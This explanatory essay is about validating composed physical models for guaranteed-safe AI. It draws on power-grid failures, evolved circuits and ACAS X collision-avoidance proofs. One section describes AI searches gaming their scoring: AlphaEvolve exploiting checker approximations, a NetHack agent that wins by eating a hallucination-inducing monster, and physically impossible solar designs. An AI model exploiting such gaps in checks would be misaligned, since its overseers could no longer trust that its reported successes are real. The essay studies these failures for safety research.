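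Some models have no documented range. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) looks for the range in which a simple model leads to the same decisions as a more detailed one. Comparing decisions suits a model's purpose better than requiring equal outputs, but it needs a detailed model that people already trust. For Columbia, more general impact simulations existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because comparing them with test results would have taken too long.

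*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) comes closest to what a verifier needs. It states each proof in the form

M, EC ⊨ P

which means that the model M has the property P under the execution conditions EC. Experiments then test whether the conditions hold in reality, and do not test the property directly. In the circuit, P could be that the capacitor stays at or below 25 volts, and EC could include the 21-volt limit on the supply. Engineers would measure the supply during an experiment and check that it kept to the limit. They should probably measure the capacitor too, because if it passed 25 volts while all the conditions held, the model would be wrong.

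*VISA* (2026) makes the evidence easier to process. It is a format for describing agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and their interactions. For each part of the model that the modeler validates, a table lists the data, the statistical method and a passing condition, such as p > 0.05. Software can check whether a result meets this condition, but the condition may be weak. In a test for differences between model and data, p > 0.05 means only that the test didn't detect a clear difference, and with little data even a poor model can pass.

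Evidence can also go out of date. A digital twin is a model that software keeps updating with data from one real system, such as a factory machine. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) therefore argues for validating the twin throughout its life. If an update changes the equations or the tested range, a proof that relied on the old ones no longer applies, and the verifier has to recheck it.

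## Power-grid models that missed real disturbances

Engineers can rarely compare a whole composed model with a failure of the real system, but they can with power grids. Grid operators maintain some of the largest composed physical models in use, with submodels from many owners, and instruments across the grid record what happens during a failure.

On August 10, 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a US agency that transmits power in the Pacific Northwest, simulated the same sequence of failures in the region's planning model, and the simulated grid stayed stable. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes the changes the model needed before it reproduced the event.

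### A stable simulation of an unstable grid

That afternoon the Northwest was sending a lot of power south to California. At 15:42 a line in Oregon carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and short-circuited, and its power shifted to other lines. Two smaller lines failed about five minutes later. Then thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to disconnect one after another because their protective equipment malfunctioned.

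Power started to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. The swings stayed roughly the same size for up to 40 seconds, then grew until the lines to California tripped at 15:48:52.

Engineers use the damping ratio ζ to describe whether such swings die out. Each full swing is about

e^(−2πζ)

times as large as the one before, so swings shrink if ζ is positive and grow if it is negative. Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur of Powertech Labs, in comments printed with the BPA paper, put the planning model's damping at 8.1 percent. At that level, each swing is 40 percent smaller than the last. The recordings show damping near zero at first, then −2.66 percent, and −7.62 percent just before the breakup, when each swing was about 60 percent larger than the last.

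The model also missed the decline in voltage, and its dip in frequency was only 60 percent as deep as the real one. Power on the Pacific DC link, a direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles, stayed constant in the simulation but oscillated in reality.

Kosterev and colleagues changed five groups of submodels:

| Submodel | In the planning model | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific DC link | two terminals and simplified controls | four terminals and the essential controls of each |
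| Automatic generation control, which raises output at selected plants after a loss | absent | present at three hydroelectric plants |
| Large steam turbines | raise output as soon as frequency falls | no immediate response |
| Voltage controls on the lower Columbia River | slower plant-level controls missing | controls and limiters included |
| Consumers' load in the Northwest and Canada | draws constant current | a mix of electric motors and other loads |

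Simulations of this kind typically, and reasonably, leave out automatic generation control, but this crisis lasted long enough for it to act. It made up for the lost McNary generators mainly by raising output farther up the Columbia River, which put more load on already strained lines and lowered the voltage further.

The DC link's submodel was too simple to show what happened next. The link's controls were designed to keep its power constant. As voltages sagged, some converters at the Oregon end reached their limits in the low part of each swing and regained control in the high part, so the link's power began to oscillate as well.

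With all five changes, the simulated damping was 0, −2.62 and −6.35 percent in the three periods, close to the recorded values.

John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory commented that a working group had reported nearly all of these modeling problems years earlier, with the possible exception of the DC link. The BPA engineers replied that the group's recommendations had been approved but not implemented.

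### Two explanations for one recording

Morison and colleagues also reproduced the growing swings, but they used no motors and instead increased the share of load that draws constant power whatever the voltage. They concluded that the DC link and generation control had some effect but were not the fundamental cause.

The two teams' models also differed on what would have prevented the breakup. In the Powertech model, retuning the stabilizers at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented it, while an extra capacitor to support the voltage at one site improved damping only from −3.2 to −2.7 percent. In the BPA model, capacitors at three sites would have prevented it.

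A toy model shows how two good fits can lead to different remedies. Suppose that the grid's normal damping is 8 percent, that loads subtract a, and that the DC link's controls subtract b:

ζ = 8 − a − b

If the recording shows damping of −3 percent, then a + b = 11, but engineers can't determine from the recording how many of the 11 points came from the loads and how many from the link. Suppose they repair the link's controls, so that b = 0. Damping returns to 8 percent if the link was responsible for all 11 points, but if the loads were, it stays at −3 percent and the grid will break up again.

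The BPA team had somewhat better evidence than a single fitted curve, because their model also matched the timing of the swings at different places and the behavior of individual converters on the link. They objected that the Powertech team had changed settings without a physical reason, for example by raising the converters' minimum firing angle from 5 to 9 degrees. The BPA team added motors to their own model because August 10 was a hot Saturday, when air conditioners and irrigation pumps would have been running.

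But they changed the loads last, because the simulated swings still had too much damping, so the change was partly a way to make the curves agree. Their warning that a model fitted to one condition may fit others badly applies here too. Hauer suggested testing whether the improved model also reproduced earlier disturbances in which a large Arizona plant had tripped, but the printed reply doesn't give a result.

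A verifier could keep every pair of values with a + b = 11 instead of picking one explanation, and accept a remedy only if it works for all the pairs. Repairing the link fails this test, because damping could then be anywhere from −3 to 8 percent. Sending less power south would pass if it added at least, say, 4 percentage points of damping in every case. Utilities faced a similar restriction in the summer of 1997, when the poor submodel of the DC link led to a 150-megawatt cut in an operating limit.

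### Plants that run on software

Since 1996, part of the grid has become harder to model. Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters or similar power electronics. An inverter's response to a disturbance depends mostly on its software and settings, whereas a conventional generator is a heavy spinning machine whose first response follows largely from physics. *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from the regional reliability organization MRO, explains that manufacturers designed these inverter-based plants without adequate specifications for the grid as a whole, and that the models did not reflect how the plants behaved.

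Planners use two main kinds of model for these plants. The voltage on one wire of a North American transmission line is roughly

v(t) = V(t) · cos(2π · 60t + θ(t))

because it alternates 60 times a second. A phasor model keeps only the size V and the angle θ, and assumes that both change slowly compared with the 60 cycles. It usually also combines the line's three wires into one quantity, called the positive sequence. This makes it fast enough to simulate a whole continent's grid, in steps of a few milliseconds. An electromagnetic transient model, or waveform model, computes v(t) itself on each wire, in steps of microseconds. It is much slower, so planners mostly use it for smaller areas.

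The phasor model leaves out or approximates much of what an inverter does within a cycle. This includes the fast loop that controls its current, the software that tracks the grid's angle, and protection that reacts to brief spikes or to a single wire. Suppose a fault lowers the voltage on one wire to 30 percent of normal and raises it on the other two to 125 percent, without changing the angles. The positive sequence is then the average,

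(0.30 + 1.25 + 1.25) / 3 ≈ 0.93

In a phasor model, the plant has 93 percent of its normal voltage and keeps running. But the real plant disconnects if its protection is set to trip when the voltage on any wire exceeds 120 percent of normal.

So the phasor model is not a sound abstraction of the plant, because the plant can do something the model doesn't allow. A sound version could allow the plant either to trip or to stay connected whenever its voltage leaves a narrow band. A verifier would then have to consider every combination of plants tripping, and would probably reject many grids that are safe. Planners could rule out some of these combinations only as owners showed which disturbances their plants withstand.

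### What NERC found

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in all. About 10,000 megawatts of this came between 2020 and 2024, a period that includes the 2021 and 2022 disturbances near Odessa, Texas. When NERC examined the models of affected plants after several of these events, it found "systemic dynamic model inaccuracies". The models that owners had supplied for studies before connecting their plants had not correctly predicted how the plants would behave.

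In 2024 NERC asked owners for basic data about their plants, such as protection settings and control modes. So few replied that NERC extended the deadline by two months. Many owners didn't have the data at hand, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. Several major owners had trouble getting even basic settings for their plant controllers.

NERC then used data on 150 plants to compare the settings owners reported from the field with those in the models. The settings below control how a plant adjusts its output when the grid's frequency moves away from 60 cycles per second.

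| Setting | Field value matches owner's model file | Field value matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before the plant responds | 42% | 35% |

These mismatches differ from the omissions in phasor models because the grid-wide model includes these settings but often has the wrong values for them. A waveform model with the same wrong values would also be wrong. The percentages don't measure how much the mismatches affect a simulation, and these settings don't decide whether a plant trips. But if owners can't supply a plant's simple settings correctly, planners have little reason to trust them on its more complicated behavior.

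On May 20, 2025, NERC followed up with a more urgent alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, which states that planning studies had not predicted the major events and that NERC's own studies could not replicate them afterward. In 1996, engineers had at least been able to repair the model until it matched the disturbance.

The alert urges owners to get two comparisons from manufacturers, one between the waveform model and measurements of the actual product, and one between the phasor models and the waveform model. This resembles a chain of abstractions, except that each link is supported by test cases instead of proofs. The alert also urges owners to check that the plant they built matches the one they studied, and to track firmware updates. An update can reset control settings to factory defaults, which could make a correct model incorrect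 even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Owners had to acknowledge the alert and answer its questions, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring its advice. NERC had already found that owners were not following its voluntary recommendations. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* attributes many of the modeling problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigor.

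### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report on March 20, 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes the event as the first European blackout driven by rising voltage.

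The grid had oscillated twice in the half hour before. Bialek (2026) attributes the first oscillation, at 0.63 cycles per second, to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant, and adds that engineers don't yet understand such oscillations well. Operators damped both oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage.

The voltage then rose further because of how Spain's renewable plants handled reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle without delivering net energy. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, so when they cut their output, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Some plants then disconnected to protect themselves, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage again. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy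 of a Blackout*, the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds.

Automatic load-shedding systems activated in both countries as designed, but they could not stop the collapse because their designers had planned mainly for falling frequency after a loss of generation. A proof that these systems met their specification would have been correct, but the specification covered a different kind of emergency.

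The expert panel used simulations to test what would have prevented the blackout, and found that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the panel also found that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, which heavy spinning machines provide and which slows down sudden changes in the grid. Too little inertia was a popular explanation for the blackout.

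However, the investigators had incomplete data about individual plants. About 208 megawatts of small wind and solar generation dropped out or quickly reduced output for unknown reasons. Operators could see very little of what rooftop solar systems were doing, so the panel used data from inverter manufacturers to show that many had tripped as the voltage rose. ENTSO-E's disclaimer says it can't guarantee the accuracy of the data, which came from many providers. The panel's main conclusion, that voltage control failed, probably doesn't depend on these details, but a simulation would need them to predict when each plant would trip.

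*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an independent study, shows how sensitive such a prediction can be. It simulates an overvoltage cascade on an artificial grid with 2,000 connection points. In one of its starting conditions, the voltage at the most exposed plant rises to 1.0999996 times normal, just below the 1.10 at which the plant's protection starts to act. If that threshold had been one percent lower, the plant could have tripped. In Spain, the panel found many plants whose protection settings diverged from the rules, including some that disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, so a planner who assumed that every plant followed the rules would have had the wrong thresholds.

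The study shows that such a cascade can follow from protection settings alone, but it doesn't reproduce the Iberian event because its grid isn't a model of Spain's.

Several of the panel's recommendations would make the next event easier to reproduce. After a major incident, operators should immediately create a shared snapshot of the European grid model, so that everyone simulates from the same starting point. They should also share models of how their grids behave over time. A permanent framework should let investigators get data from grid operators and plant owners without negotiating legal terms each time. Power Magazine notes that all the recommendations are voluntary.

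Some of the weaknesses were known before the blackout. UKERC writes that Spain's grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points to repeated overvoltages and disconnections before the blackout. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in how people assign responsibility, paid for this review.

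### Testing the parts again and again

After 1996, the organization that coordinates the western grid began to require baseline tests of power plants and updates every five years. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that engineers used the results directly to validate the grid model. A synchrophasor is a time-stamped measurement of the size and angle of a voltage or current. The time stamps let engineers line up recordings from distant places.

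Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, describe how engineers check grid models against recordings from phasor measurement units (PMUs). The engineers choose a suitable disturbance, reconstruct the state of the grid just before it, simulate what happened, and compare the result with the recording. Allen and Kosterev warn that models become less accurate without regular comparisons, because equipment changes and because small errors in several submodels can add up to a large one.

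Recordings at the interface between a plant and the grid are especially useful because engineers can feed the recorded voltage and frequency into the plant's submodel alone and check whether the simulated power matches the recorded power. In the toy model above, engineers with a recording at the DC link's own terminals could estimate b separately, and then a would follow from a + b = 11. The plant's owner also can't blame a mismatch on errors elsewhere in the grid model.

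Texas RE (2025), the reliability organization for Texas, distinguishes model verification from model validation in its account of a changing NERC standard. Verification compares the model's structure and settings with the documentation of the real equipment, which is much weaker than proving safety. Validation compares simulated results with measurements. Each can miss errors that the other finds. A simulation may match a recording of a mild disturbance even though a trip threshold in the model is wrong, because the voltage never reached the threshold. A model can also have every documented setting right but omit an important mechanism.

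Consumer load has been the hardest part of the models to fix. Kosterev (2013) wrote that engineers could tune load models to reproduce past events, but that the models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail". Nobody can test millions of air conditioners the way an owner tests a generator, and the mix of loads changes with the weather and the time of day. In 1996, the two teams also disagreed most about the load submodel.

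### Could an AI world model be repaired this way?

Grid engineers can learn from failures because grids can be restored afterward. Spain's transmission system was fully back by about 4:00 the next morning, and investigators could then collect recordings. A world model for guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to prevent some events that people might not recover from, so waiting for one to correct the model would defeat its purpose.

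Engineers can learn some of what these failures taught from smaller disturbances, including ones they create on purpose. On the morning of August 10, 1996, a braking resistor, which briefly absorbs power, disturbed the grid, and the recording showed damping of 8.4 percent. By mid-afternoon, measured damping was below 4 percent. A runtime monitor tracking damping could have warned operators before the final failures, and BPA later began work on one. AI developers could likewise run deliberate tests and record near misses.

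But mild tests reveal little about mechanisms that appear only under stress. Hauer noted that earlier studies had repeatedly found that the DC link had little effect on damping, and that this was a main reason why engineers gave a full model of it low priority. The link's converters began to oscillate only when falling voltage pushed them to their limits. The ordinary tests were accurate, but this mechanism was inactive in the conditions they covered. A safety proof about an AI system in extreme circumstances would have the same problem if it relied on tests in ordinary ones, much as Crater's users relied on tests with small pieces of foam.

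The repair also needs someone responsible for each submodel. A power plant has an owner, who can measure the plant and correct its model. Grid operators have some leverage over the owner before the plant enters service, and NERC urges that the model match the plant's measured performance before the plant reaches full commercial operation. But NERC found owners who didn't know their own plants' settings. Naming an owner therefore achieves little unless the owner has the data, expertise and incentive to keep the model current.

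Much of what an AI world model has to describe resembles consumers' load more than a power plant. No one owns the behavior of a market or a population, and no one could certify a model of it by testing each part. The software in the model may have owners, but they can change it far more often than every five years.

Maintainers could still copy the part of the system that works. They could name a responsible party for every submodel that can have one, set an expiry date for the submodel's tests, and let no proof rely on the submodel after that date or after an unreviewed software update. For submodels that can't have a responsible party, they would have to allow a wide set of possible behaviors, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for people. Experience with the grid suggests that this set should include responses that have not yet been recorded, though someone would still have to think of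 them.

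## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had left out

Nobody was searching for the gaps in Crater or the grid models. An AI system that plans with a world model compares many plans and keeps the one that scores best, and a plan can score well because the model is wrong about it. Two experiments with evolved electronic circuits show how readily a search finds effects that engineers leave out of their models.

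### A tone detector without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) describes using a genetic algorithm to configure a chip. A genetic algorithm scores a set of designs, then makes new ones from the best, with random changes. The chip was a grid of small logic cells, and software could set what each cell computed and which neighbors it took input from. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits specified its full configuration.

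The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, so the 100 cells had to measure intervals roughly a hundred thousand times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

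The algorithm kept 50 configurations at a time. It loaded each one into the real chip, fed it ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and undid the change whenever performance dropped. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no path of connections to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

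A verifier could have correctly proved from the diagram that the unconnected cells were irrelevant, but the proof would not have held for the chip. Circuit diagrams are usually reliable because designers follow rules, such as synchronizing the parts with a clock, that keep the gates behaving like ideal logic. Thompson describes conventional design as breaking a system into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. Engineers who compose models depend on the same restrictions, but his search didn't have to follow them.

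The circuit worked over the roughly 10°C range of temperatures that the chip had experienced during the experiment. But when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones.

He suspected that the circuit also relied on its particular chip, since nominally identical chips differ slightly in their delays and capacitances. But in this paper he tested only another region of the same chip. The best circuit scored about 7 percent lower there, while another member of the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

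### An oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave. The circuit had to oscillate at 25 kilohertz using ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

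Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits gave only weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. They scored well partly because the scoring rewarded amplifiers and sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which the radio signals were steady enough to pass. Still, an engineer simulating the board would probably not have thought to include the PCs.

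Some of the working oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to zero volts, and they failed when Layzell unplugged it.

Both searches scored circuits on real hardware, so the behavior that earned each circuit its score was real. An AI system that plans inside a world model gets its scores from the model instead, so it can settle on a plan that relies on effects that exist only in the model.

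### Why search favors a model's errors

A model's score for a plan can be written as

score = true value + error

A planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the plan's true value plus the model's error. A high true value and a large error in the plan's favor both raise the score, so the winner tends to have both. Suppose true values and errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 10 plans then scores about 2.2 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6. On average, half of each winning score is error. Comparing more plans still finds better ones, but it also makes the model overrate the winner by more.

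For a safety guarantee, the important errors are unsafe plans that pass the check. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is of this kind. A planner that picks a candidate at random runs a risk of 0.1 percent. If it generates 1,000 independent candidates, the probability that at least one of them is unsafe but passes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the gap in the model has no effect on scores, the winner is no more likely to be unsafe than any other candidate, so the risk remains 0.1 percent. If the gap makes unsafe plans score higher than all the others, the planner will choose one whenever the candidates include one, and the risk is 63 percent. With 5,000 candidates it is over 99 percent. Thompson's search made about 250,000 evaluations. They weren't independent, because each generation built on the last, but building on earlier designs helps a search reach designs far too rare to find by random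 sampling.

The capacitor circuit from the first section shows why a gap in the model may well raise a plan's score. Suppose the real circuit contains a 1-henry coil that the model omits. A coil that small causes no overshoot if the source steps up to 24 volts, so the omission is harmless in that case.

If a planner can set the source anywhere up to 100 volts and must charge the capacitor to 24 volts as fast as possible without exceeding 25, the best plan in the model is to apply 100 volts for 27 milliseconds and then drop the source to 24. The model predicts that the capacitor will reach 24 volts at that moment and stay there. In the real circuit, the coil keeps the current flowing after the drop, and the capacitor's voltage peaks at about 25.6. The coil matters most in fast plans, which are what the planner was asked to find.

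### Recent exploits, and a design that held up

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) has a separate category for stories of evolutionary searches that exploited unknown bugs. Newer AI systems do the same. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a language model guided a search for better solar panel shapes. The first runs got extremely high scores with designs that violated the laws of physics. Some had floating tiers, and others exploited the way the optics simulator divides up continuous space. The researchers repeatedly ran the search, looked for impossible designs, and patched the scoring or the simulator.

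A checker can leave gaps even in mathematics, where there is no physical hardware to model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes work with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves candidate solutions to mathematical problems. Some checkers tested only a discrete approximation of a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the approximation instead of solving the problem.

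World models learned from data can have a systematic bias that a planner can exploit. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a released robot world model on 484 action sequences they had confirmed as failures. The model gave 79 percent of them a success value above 0.5. The researchers then altered successful demonstrations, recorded which altered versions failed, and trained further models on the results. This reduced the figure to between 30 and 43 percent, but the model with the lowest figure misjudged 38 percent of the successful sequences, compared with about 31 percent.

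A search doesn't always end in an exploit. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an AI agent adjusted about 1,650 values in the computer model of a magnesium stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open, to reduce the strain on it. The researchers checked one of its designs in an independent, more detailed simulation that the agent had never used, where the strain was 14 percent lower than in the original design. Checking a design in a model kept out of the search is a useful test, though both models may omit the same thing.

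### Wider models, tested conditions and weaker search

One reply is to let the model allow more behaviors than the real system has. In the circuit, engineers could treat the inductance as unknown, between 0 and 1 henry. The verifier would then reject the fast plan because of the 25.6-volt peak. But if they set the upper bound at half a henry, the highest peak would be 24.9 volts, and the plan would pass even though it breaks the limit in reality. A planner that searches for the fastest plan that passes will also tend to use up whatever margin the range provides. And a range for inductance doesn't cover effects that nobody has listed.

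Developers can also restrict plans to well-tested conditions. If tests of the circuit covered only source voltages up to 24 volts, this rule would exclude the 100-volt plan. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a softer version to learned robot models by penalizing imagined sequences that seem unreliable. In simulated tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 63.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 56.8 percent for an earlier method and 48.7 percent before any training in the world model. But the penalty depends on a detector of unreliable predictions, and a search can favor plans that the detector misjudges.

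The conditions to test are also not obvious. Before the oscillator experiments, few people would have thought to include the soldering iron. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this might not work, because nobody can test every combination.

The last reply is to limit how hard the system optimizes. For example, it could choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of its candidates. Even if every unsafe plan that passes is in that tenth, such plans make up at most 1 percent of it. In general, if a share r of all candidates is unsafe but passes, and the system chooses at random from the top share q, then

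risk ≤ r / q

This bound holds no matter how much the gap raises the scores. But using it requires knowing r, which is hard to estimate for gaps that nobody has found. The risk also accumulates, from 1 percent for one plan to 63 percent over 100 independent plans.

*DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching harder can gain little. Its robot system can generate 32 proposed actions and take the one rated highest by a learned critic, which was trained partly on imagined outcomes. In three sets of simulated trials, this changed the success rate from 68 to 70.75 percent, from 64.25 to 65.25 percent, and from 64.25 to 63.75 percent. A second method, which trained the robot in imagination but kept it close to human demonstrations, improved results in all three. Liu and colleagues think choosing the best of many proposals amplifies the critic's errors, and they call for ways to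 stop optimizing before the system begins to exploit those errors.

### A model with no gap to find

A sound abstraction escapes the argument altogether. Its safety proofs carry over to the real system, so the share of unsafe plans that pass is zero, and for any number of candidates N the probability of finding one is

1 − (1 − 0)ᴺ = 0

Such a model can still be wrong, but only by rejecting plans that are safe. The planner can search as hard as it likes.

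This works only if the model is sound for every plan the planner may propose, including plans no engineer would consider. For physical hardware, someone has to establish, by measurement as well as proof, that the device never does anything the model excludes. Thompson writes that fully describing his chip would take coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon, which he considers impractical.

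Bird and Layzell report a simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the real oscillators, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. The simulation wasn't a sound abstraction, because it ruled out behavior that the real circuits showed. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30 percent, so a sound model would also have to cover the differences between individual parts.

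Chip designers avoid most of this difficulty by restricting their designs until a simple model fits. AI developers could similarly restrict a planner to actions for which they have good evidence that the model is sound, and have the verifier reject everything else. They would lose some efficient solutions, as Thompson would have lost his 32-cell circuit. They would still depend on tests to show that the model is sound within those limits, and on a runtime monitor to catch some of what the tests missed.

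An optimizer can make those tests more demanding. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that a system optimizing against a model can reveal errors that ordinary validation misses. Developers could therefore search for exploits before relying on a model, as the solar researchers did. Even if that search finds none, a stronger one might. In an example from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent had to reach a character deep in the dungeon of the computer game NetHack. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters look like that character, and the game's scoring counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding the loophole, so developers would have to repeat the search each time they deploy a more capable planner.

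## Aircraft collision avoidance, where a proof is paired with a runtime check

For some machines, engineers can already restrict actions to those they have proved safe in a physical model, and check during operation that the model still fits. Aircraft collision avoidance is a well-studied example, and it comes closest to what guaranteed-safe AI proposes. Researchers have checked hundreds of billions of recommendations to pilots against a proof about the motion of two aircraft. Some of them have also developed monitors that detect when such a proof no longer applies.

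### Advice from a table

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing to succeed TCAS, the system on large passenger aircraft. Both issue instructions to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one of these, but never to turn. They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

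ACAS X looks up its advisories in a large table. To build the table, its designers modeled encounters with probabilities for how each aircraft might move, and an optimizer then scored every possible advisory in every situation. The scoring subtracts many points for a near collision. It also subtracts a few for an alert, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupts them too often. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the highest score.

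Nobody wrote down reasons for the individual entries, so the table is about as hard to read as a trained neural network. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore built a simpler model of two aircraft instead of trying to verify the table directly. They proved in which situations each advisory is safe, then looked up what the table advises in those situations. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, their model is the world model, the absence of near collisions is the safety specification, and the table stands in for the AI system.

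### Motion and decisions in one model

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. Here the motion is that of the pilot's own aircraft and another one, the intruder. Let r be the horizontal distance between them, c the speed at which it shrinks, h the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft, and v the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft relative to the intruder. Then

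r′ = −c
h′ = −v
v′ = a

where a is the vertical acceleration that the pilot chooses. The decisions form a loop. The system keeps its advisory or issues a new one, the pilot chooses an acceleration, the aircraft move for a while, and the loop starts again. The model is nondeterministic about the pilot, who may accelerate in any way that complies with the advisory.

The theorem has the form

safe start → [(advise; accelerate; move)*] no near collision

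The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that the claim after them holds however the loop runs. The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

Because infinitely many repetitions cannot be checked one by one, the proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each repetition, and rules out a near collision. In the basic version of the theorem, the invariant is the safe region of an advisory.

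### A safe region in numbers

Suppose the two aircraft are flying level toward each other, 5,500 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally between 10 and 12 seconds from now. ACAS X advises the pilot to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The pilot reacts immediately and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared.

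This is the slowest climb that complies. It takes about three seconds to reach the advised rate, and from then on the height gained after t seconds is

25t − 25²/(2 · 8) ≈ 25t − 39

After 10 seconds the aircraft has gained 211 feet, and any other climb that complies takes it higher. An intruder less than 111 feet above the aircraft's original altitude will therefore be more than 100 feet below it when they meet. So the safe region at this distance and speed is

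h < 111 feet

An intruder at 150 feet is outside the region because the slowest climb would pass within 61 feet of it. An intruder at 400 feet is also outside, even though the slowest climb would stay well below it, because the advisory sets only a minimum climb rate and a pilot who climbs faster could hit the intruder.

A slow reaction shrinks the region. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before climbing, the aircraft has gained only 86 feet when the critical period begins, and the limit on h drops to −14 feet, so even an intruder at the same altitude is now outside the region. The full model is stricter because it also allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

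Jeannin and colleagues wrote the region in two forms and proved them equivalent. One refers to all future times, which makes the proof easier. The other needs only arithmetic on the current positions and speeds, so a computer can quickly check it against the table. The result has remained useful beyond the version of ACAS X it was written for. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same theorem to show how a safety proof can carry over when engineers rewrite a model.

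### Checking 648 billion states

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports the comparison, which covered all 648,591,384,375 states for which the system's thirteenth version stored scores. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region and some other advisory was inside its own. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3 percent of the states, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, compared with 2.4 percent with no delay.

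The remaining 97.7 percent include states where no available advisory satisfies the proved condition, so not all of them were safe. The 2016 paper reports more than 10 billion such states. Its own version of the check covered only the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, and again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8 percent of the states checked.

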